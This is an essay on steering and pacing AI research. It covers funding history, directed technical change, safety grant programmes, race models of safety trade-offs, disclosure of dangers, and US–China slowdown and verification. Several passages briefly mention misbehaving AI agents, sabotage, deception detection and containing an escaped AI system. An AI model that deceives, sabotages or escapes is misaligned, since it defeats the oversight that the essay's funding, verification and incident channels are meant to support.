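Alvey covered software engineering, microchips, user interface design and AI. Luke Georghiou, who helped to evaluate it, recalls in *To every thing there is a season* (2018) that the AI researchers renamed their subject "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" to distance it from Lighthill's critical review. The computer scientist Roger Needham, who co-wrote a favourable reassessment in 1982, had basically agreed with Lighthill nine years earlier.

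Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. During the years of British funding cuts, it had developed a version of the programming language Prolog, which strongly influenced the Japanese project that led Britain to reverse those cuts.

Georghiou's team found that Alvey had largely met its technical aims and built up a large community of researchers. But few British companies were willing or able to use the results, and the largest participants kept losing ground to competitors. The programme funded only early-stage research, because Margaret Thatcher's government disliked subsidising anything close to the market. The programme also did little to train people or involve future users. The funding brought researchers back to AI within a few years but didn't create an industry around them.

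### Were the reviewers right?

Both reviews judged the systems of their time fairly well. Hutchins, who regrets the damage ALPAC did, agrees that translations were poor and didn't justify the spending. He faults the committee for considering only the American government's need to read Russian and ignoring commerce and other languages. He also thinks it overstated the cost of the research, because its total of $20 million over ten years included computer equipment, conferences and its own expenses. He puts the true figure nearer $12 million or $13 million.

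In 1990, Lam checked Lighthill's judgements and found more right than wrong. Computers still couldn't reliably read most handwriting or follow continuous speech. Machine translation had done better than Lighthill expected, though mostly through conventional computing and very large dictionaries. Lighthill had also failed to foresee that engineers would build useful programs from simplified neural networks, the approach behind today's frontier models.

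His forecasts held up for the period he meant them to cover. He reported a general view that nobody in the twentieth century would build a highly general system able to learn from a large body of knowledge, and he refused to speculate beyond that century. His prediction that AI would break up into separate specialities looks worst today. About fifty years later, a single frontier model can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, and its developers built it with general learning methods.

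The mistake was to treat a poor forecast for the next decade or two as enough reason not to fund research. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of producing savings worth £1 billion. A reviewer who predicts failure will be right 19 times out of 20, but the project is still worth up to £50 million, before allowing for the long wait. Lam reasoned similarly about a European translation project, which he thought was unlikely to succeed but would be valuable enough if it did to justify the funding.

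Nobody knows how much sooner useful AI would have arrived without the cuts. Lam acknowledges the argument that Lighthill's pessimism was partly self-fulfilling. But computers in the 1970s were far too slow for anything like today's training, and researchers in other countries kept working, so a decade of cuts in one country probably delayed the field by much less than a decade.

### Why research keeps going in the same direction

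Economists call the study of such choices directed technical change. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed much of the modern theory. It starts from the idea that researchers and companies go where the expected return is highest. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, which Acemoglu published with three colleagues in 2012, applies this to clean and dirty technologies:

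clean return / dirty return = (η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d)

The subscripts c and d stand for the clean and dirty sectors. η is the chance that a research project succeeds, p is the price of the sector's output, L is the size of its workforce, and A is how advanced its technology already is. α is the share of machines in production. A bigger workforce means a bigger market for new machines, and better existing technology gives researchers more to build on. Success therefore attracts more research, which leads to further success.

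This is why a temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect. In a simple example, the returns to two fields depend only on their accumulated results. Field A starts with 100 units and field B with 60. Researchers all choose the field with the higher return, and that field grows by 20% a year. Without a subsidy, everyone works on A forever. A subsidy that raises the return on B by 70% makes its 60 units worth 102, so everyone moves to B. After three years B has about 104 units to A's 100, and researchers stay even if the subsidy ends.

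Waiting makes the change more expensive. If the government acts three years later, A has grown to about 173 units while B still has 60. The subsidy must now raise the return on B by nearly 190% and last six years.

The result depends on the two technologies being good substitutes, as electric and petrol cars are. Some choices in AI fit this reasonably well, such as whether to build software that helps a radiologist or software that replaces one. Safety and capability research fit it less well, because a developer needs both. A funder can't expect safety research to replace capability research once it gets ahead, so funding for safety may have to be permanent.

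### What it costs to move a scientist

In the model, researchers can change fields at no cost. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, measured the actual cost using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which provides most US government funding for biomedical research. Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but it also sets aside money for narrow subjects it chooses, such as childhood brain tumours. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Myers reports that it typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each competition.

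Myers first asked whether the winners did anything they wouldn't have done otherwise. Because winners tend to be better scientists than losers, he compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject the NIH had chosen. Both effects faded after four to five years.

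Myers estimated the price of a change in direction by measuring how similar each scientist's earlier work was to each competition's subject, and looking at who applied. If scientists enter a competition far from their earlier work only when it offers more money, Myers can infer from their decisions how much they need to make the move worthwhile. By this method, a scientist would expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, a common shift in the data. The NIH's usual grants are all smaller than that.

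An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a slightly different change would cost an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding. In both versions, familiarity with the subject matters much more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a competition's subject raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did.

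*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) finds that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than make up for the grants' high cost.

The fading effect may still be consistent with the theory that a temporary subsidy can cause lasting change. A grant of $2 million or $3 million supports a few laboratories and leaves the rest of the field as it was, so the scientists' old subjects still offer the better return when the money runs out. To make a change last, a funder would probably have to pay enough people for long enough to create new journals, jobs and results to build on.

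The estimates may also be too high for AI. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment and years of training, while many machine learning researchers can start on a safety problem with the computers and programming skills they already have. Myers also studied established researchers. A funder can avoid some of the cost of switching by paying for doctoral students, who haven't chosen a speciality yet.

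### Programmes that aim at direction

Several public and philanthropic programmes now try to move AI research towards safety or give outsiders the means to do it. The table lists some of the larger announcements.

| Programme | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA) | mathematical guarantees that an AI system's actions are safe | £59 million over several years |
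| The Alignment Project (led by Britain's AI Security Institute) | research grants on alignment, plus access to computing power | £15 million at its launch in July 2025; about £27 million by early 2026 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US National Science Foundation) | university research on systems with predictable safety | $20 million, announced in 2023 |
| Technical AI safety grants (Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving) | a wide range of safety research | about $40 million in a 2025 call for proposals |
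| Isambard-AI (British government) | a supercomputer for public research | £225 million |

Safeguarded AI is the most specific about direction. Its researchers want people to write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a precise list of what must not happen there. An AI system then proposes a plan along with a proof that the plan is safe within that model. A much simpler program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system. But the proof doesn't cover dangers the model leaves out, so most of the difficulty lies in describing the world accurately.

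The Alignment Project funds many approaches and involves AI companies as well as governments and charities. It also provides computing power, because a university team with a grant but no chips can't study large models. The American government has a similar scheme, the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024 and shares computers and data with academics. An official task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years.

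These budgets are tiny compared with those of the leading companies. The two British safety programmes total about £86 million, or roughly $115 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, or about $115 million every eight or nine days. Spending has grown since then. Even the $1 billion annual spending threshold in California's SB 27 is more than eight times what the two programmes will spend in total.

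Publicly owned chips are scarce too. Isambard-AI has about 5,400, each about as fast as an H100, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy all of them for about a year and a half. Isambard-AI can support many smaller studies of existing models, but it can't train a frontier model for the public sector.

### Steering AI towards work that complements people

Economists have also proposed changing AI's direction because of its effect on workers. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz ask which innovations a government should encourage if it cares about how income is shared. They favour technologies that make workers more valuable, especially low-paid workers, and goods that take a lot of labour to produce.

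If a government could compensate everyone who lost out, it could let companies develop whatever was most productive and then share the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that steering is worth more where social safety nets work badly. In their model, the value of steering also rises at first as technology makes labour less valuable. Beyond a certain point, the value of steering falls because few workers could earn a good living whichever tools companies built, and redistribution becomes the better policy. Research should then aim to improve people's lives rather than their productivity at work.

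Acemoglu thinks companies put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into tools that let workers do new things. For example, an electrician with an AI assistant might diagnose faults that used to need a specialist. In *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), he, David Autor and Simon Johnson propose publicly funding technology that complements people and setting up a centre of AI expertise inside government to advise on which systems public schools and health services should buy. As the market-size term in his formula implies, a large and reliable customer can attract research as effectively as a grant.

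They would also change taxes. Acemoglu and two other colleagues estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more but equipment and software at around 5%. A company could therefore gain by replacing a worker even if the machine was no better. Equalising the rates would affect every company's decisions without officials needing to pick the right projects.

The same frontier model can help a worker or replace one, depending on how an employer uses it. A grant for an AI tool that assists nurses does little to change the underlying model. Taxes and public purchasing seem more promising because they affect how employers use a model after its developers have built it. If AI becomes better than people at most work, even a tool designed to assist may soon do the job alone, and Korinek and Stiglitz's case for redistribution becomes stronger than the case for changing AI's direction.

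### Too little money, and possible side effects

The most obvious objection is that there is too little public money to matter. Public funding has largely lost its power to slow frontier AI. The ALPAC and Lighthill reports could affect whole fields because governments paid for much of the work, but if every government stopped funding AI research tomorrow, the leading companies would still have billions of dollars a year of their own to spend.

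Research funding can change what people know about AI and which safeguards exist. Companies have little reason to pay for work that helps everyone equally, such as an independent test or a method for detecting deception in a rival's model. Good tests and methods are often cheap to develop, and a company can apply them to a model that cost far more to train. For work that needs frontier-scale computing, however, rules that shift companies' own chips towards safety research could provide much more computing power than any current grant programme.

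Grants may also pay for research that would have happened anyway. Myers's comparison of equally good applicants is encouraging, since winning changed what scientists worked on. But many AI safety researchers could find jobs at companies, and if these researchers are scarce, a new programme may mainly raise salaries or move people between employers. Funders can reduce this problem by training newcomers and choosing subjects that companies neglect. They could also follow rejected applicants of similar quality, as Myers did, to see what those applicants worked on instead.

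The hardest objection is that safety research can make AI more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed in 2017, partly to teach AI systems goals that are hard to specify. It made models easier to direct, but it also later helped turn text predictors into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use, which made models much more profitable to build.

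A safety project can be worth funding even if it also speeds up capabilities. If a grant brings an important safeguard forward by a year and the next capability by a month, people gain eleven months with the safeguard before that capability arrives. But nobody can measure either effect in advance, and applicants have an incentive to be optimistic about the first and say little about the second. Funders can lower the risk by favouring subjects with less commercial use, such as security against theft, tests for sabotage and monitors that catch misbehaviour. They would still have to accept that some of the most useful alignment research, which makes models reliably do what people intend, will also increase sales of those models.

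## Whether slowing down or publishing progress helps rivals

A safety method that one laboratory publishes can make its competitors' models more useful too. Critics of tracking and pacing AI similarly argue that published progress can push rivals to go faster, and that whoever slows down can lose to those who don't.

### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about information into a model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

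score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins, and only its safety matters. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. The model also includes enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

The table shows the results of the model's formulas for two teams with an enmity of 1. A higher μ means capability matters more in the race and cutting corners matters less.

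| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 15% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% | 30% |

When μ = 2, a team that knows nothing and cuts its safety by 0.1 gains about 5 percentage points in its chance of winning. But it also adds a 10-point risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway. The two effects cancel out, so the team has no reason to cut.

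Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that number. A chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. If A also knows B's capability, it knows that B could reach a score of 1.2 by dropping all precautions. A can guard against losing to that score only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70%.

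The same knowledge would help if B were far behind. With B at 0.3, A could be completely safe and still win. For μ = 2, the knowledge does more harm in close races than good in uneven ones, on average. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means the other team is weak too. Once they know both capabilities, the winner can be dangerous even if both teams are strong, as long as they are close.

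The order of the last two rows depends on how hostile the teams are. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the formulas give a 56% chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know both.

### Luck, distance and hostility

In that model the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, then:

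P(first state wins) = sigmoid(m × (k₁ − k₂))

The parameter m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.3 has a 57% chance of winning when m is 1, 86% when m is 6 and almost 100% when m is 20. In the main example, which has an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. When m is low, a small lead has little effect on who wins, so close rivals gain too little from cutting corners to make it worthwhile.

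Risk is higher under the assumption that the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, which seems realistic for AI, since several companies run powerful models at once. The follower's attitude also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

The leading American AI companies are closely matched, which is when public knowledge of their progress does the most harm. But a company that comes second by two months can still have millions of customers in the same market, so the race between them probably isn't very decisive yet. Recursive self-improvement could make it decisive by turning a small lead into a large one. Governments would then have the greatest need for detailed progress figures, but the figures would also be most dangerous to publish.

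Neither model includes a government that uses the information to set limits. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other, and so to reach agreements.

### What news of progress has set off

President Eisenhower gave little priority to the speed of the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States had its own satellite in orbit by January 1958.

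Secrecy drove the missile race of the same years. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues also quote Albert Einstein, who said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

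The clearest example in AI of news of progress spurring a competitor comes from OpenAI's own account of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As Ding (2026) recounts in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, OpenAI launched a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Because the news was a rumour, a policy of not publishing wouldn't have stopped it.

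The effect of Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Mythos is less clear. OpenAI soon expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools, but that programme had existed since February. Public records don't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

There is at least as much evidence that publishing progress encouraged caution. Mythos led the White House to consider reviewing such models before release. The speed-up in AI research was one of Amodei's main reasons for proposing a slowdown. Despite having competitors, OpenAI published its log-perplexity scores to start a discussion of common limits, and Anthropic responded with its own scores within two weeks. But security incidents such as the Hugging Face hack probably encouraged more caution than any published measurement did.

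Publishing scores for released models seems unlikely to intensify the race much, because companies can already test each other's products. Legislators and voters have far fewer ways to find out how these models perform. The argument for secrecy is stronger for unreleased models.

### Warnings that advertise a lead

Ding models a company that discovers a danger in its own unreleased work. A public warning helps defenders, who can repair their software, for example, but a rival can also take it as a sign that the company has made progress. Companies with the most valuable leads therefore keep quiet more often. In a numerical example, 18% of the advanced companies that find a danger report it, compared with 28% of the others.

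The rival in this example speeds up after 61% of warnings, yet the warnings still slightly reduce the risk of an accident. If a government then offers a larger reward for reporting, companies report more, but the rival speeds up every time and the total risk rises. Without any outside reward, voluntary warnings always lower the risk in this model, because the company would suffer from an accident too and so wouldn't issue a warning that did more harm than good.

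Adding a confidential channel to the original example works much better than raising the reward. Companies can then warn some defenders without the rival seeing the warning. The rival speeds up after only 8% of the remaining public warnings, and the reduction in risk becomes more than six times as large. These numbers are invented, so they can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be in practice. But the example supports publishing general capability levels while sending details of new dangers privately to those who can fix them.

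### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Most warnings about losing an AI race concern China. Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, assumes that pacing would be good for safety and asks whether the United States could do it without losing the race. Parrack argues that America's lead in research is only a few months, while its lead in computing power amounts to several years.

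Other estimates of that lead are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts America's share of computing capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, or about six to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one and rising. Parrack's figure is nine to one.

Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. With equally capable models, that might make its research 1.9 times as fast, because research speed increases less than proportionally with computing power. Even with equal models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China put half its chips into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much computing power left for everything else.

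Parrack adds that a lead is worth little if spies can quickly copy the technology behind it, and that slower development would give companies time to improve their security. It might also prevent serious mistakes. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents.

The weakest part of the case is the suggestion that pacing might therefore not slow progress at all. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, while supporters of a 15% cap on research compute hope the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

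A cap that strict could also eliminate the American advantage in research compute. If an American company had to cut its research share from 64% to 15% while its Chinese rival kept using 64%, the American company would go from 3.5 times as much research compute as its rival to about 18% less. A cap of about 18% would give the two companies equal research compute. The United States would still have far more computing power for other uses, but it could no longer rely on faster research.

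Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. In the first, China pools its chips in one project while American companies compete separately. If four American companies shared the American total equally, each would have 2.25 times as much computing power as all of China. A 15% cap would let each company use about a third as much computing power for research as China has in total, and China could exceed that by pooling half its chips. The American government could then raise the cap or let companies combine their research, but it would have to know about the Chinese project first.

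Export controls might also fail. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes the Chinese chipmaker SMIC as far behind Taiwan's TSMC, whose advantage depends on machines that only one Dutch company has managed to build. The paper predicts that China will rely partly on smuggling. But even if China's computing power doubled relative to America's every year, China would need just over three years to catch up. The risk that controls fail is therefore a stronger objection to a long slowdown than to a one-year delay.

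Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident. If it could still do research 1.9 times as fast as its rival, it could catch up from three months behind in a little over three months at full speed. That is reassuring only if officials notice that the country is behind, and if a few months behind does no lasting harm.

People who think falling behind even briefly could be disastrous expect the race to be decisive. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Anthropic has described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States protects its lead by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic thinks cooperation with China on safety is more likely in the first scenario. Amodei likewise wants to coordinate with China while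 keeping the export controls.

Even if winning the race would be decisive, racing isn't automatically a country's best choice, because the winner may lose control of what it builds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The result depends strongly on how much a country gains by winning and how sure it is that superintelligence is possible, and nobody can measure either yet.

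### How closely followers keep up

A slowdown in America would probably slow China too. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil, and worse models and algorithms to steal. *America First* extends this argument to open-weight models from the rest of the world, though it relies on one researcher's rough estimate of why Chinese developers have succeeded.

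The current gap is small. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the open-weight gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The full gap is larger because the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released.

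A three-month lead is about 3.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies kept theirs, the Chinese companies would catch up in six months. If having less to copy cut the Chinese pace from 14 to 10 points a year, catching up would take 14 months. With a lead of six to seven months, both times would roughly double. American companies therefore seem able to slow down alone for a limited period without losing their lead. The length of that period depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying.

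### What two governments would have to check

A longer slowdown would probably need an agreement. In the model from *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies that face a high enough risk of disaster each prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't observe each other well, this becomes a war of attrition, with each holding out in the hope that the others will give up first. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that people behave similarly when they think they are losing, although players in an experiment risk much less than a government does.

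An agreement to limit research compute would require each government to confirm:

- how many advanced chips the other country has, including smuggled chips and those it rents abroad
- how much of their time goes to making AI more capable
- which models do AI research, if the agreement also delays the use of new ones
- that no large data centre is missing from the accounts

Small auditing errors matter more to the country with fewer chips. If audits could miss 6% of a country's computing power, in line with Dean and Larsen's estimate for companies, the United States could hide an amount equal to more than half of China's total, while China could hide less than 1% of the American total. China would therefore have good reason to demand stricter inspections than the United States needs.

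Hidden sites are a risk with both nuclear weapons and AI. South Africa refused international inspections of its reactors and had built six nuclear weapons by 1990, even though the United States was suspicious enough to stop selling it nuclear fuel. A secret AI project would need a lot of electricity and thousands of chips, but perhaps not a giant data centre, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Inspectors also cannot count better algorithms, which could let a country do more with the chips it has declared.

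An inspector could confirm that a company is within its limit without telling the other government how capable the company's best model is. This would give each side the assurance it needs to hold back, while reducing the risk described in the race models, that a side speeds up when it learns the race is close.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

The United States and China have taken only the first steps towards such an agreement. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The announcement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs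 (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. If the two countries agreed on how to test a model, they could more easily agree later on what a model must not be able to do.

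The incident channel sends warnings to the rival, whereas a confidential warning in Ding's model works because the rival never sees it. An alert could still be worthwhile if it helped contain an escaped AI system or prevented a military misunderstanding, but it should probably reveal as little as possible about how the system works. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

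Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes a more specific commitment that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

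Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the United States and China did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls. New American restrictions on chips have added to the strain. None of the announced steps limits the pace of AI development or lets either country inspect the other's data centres.
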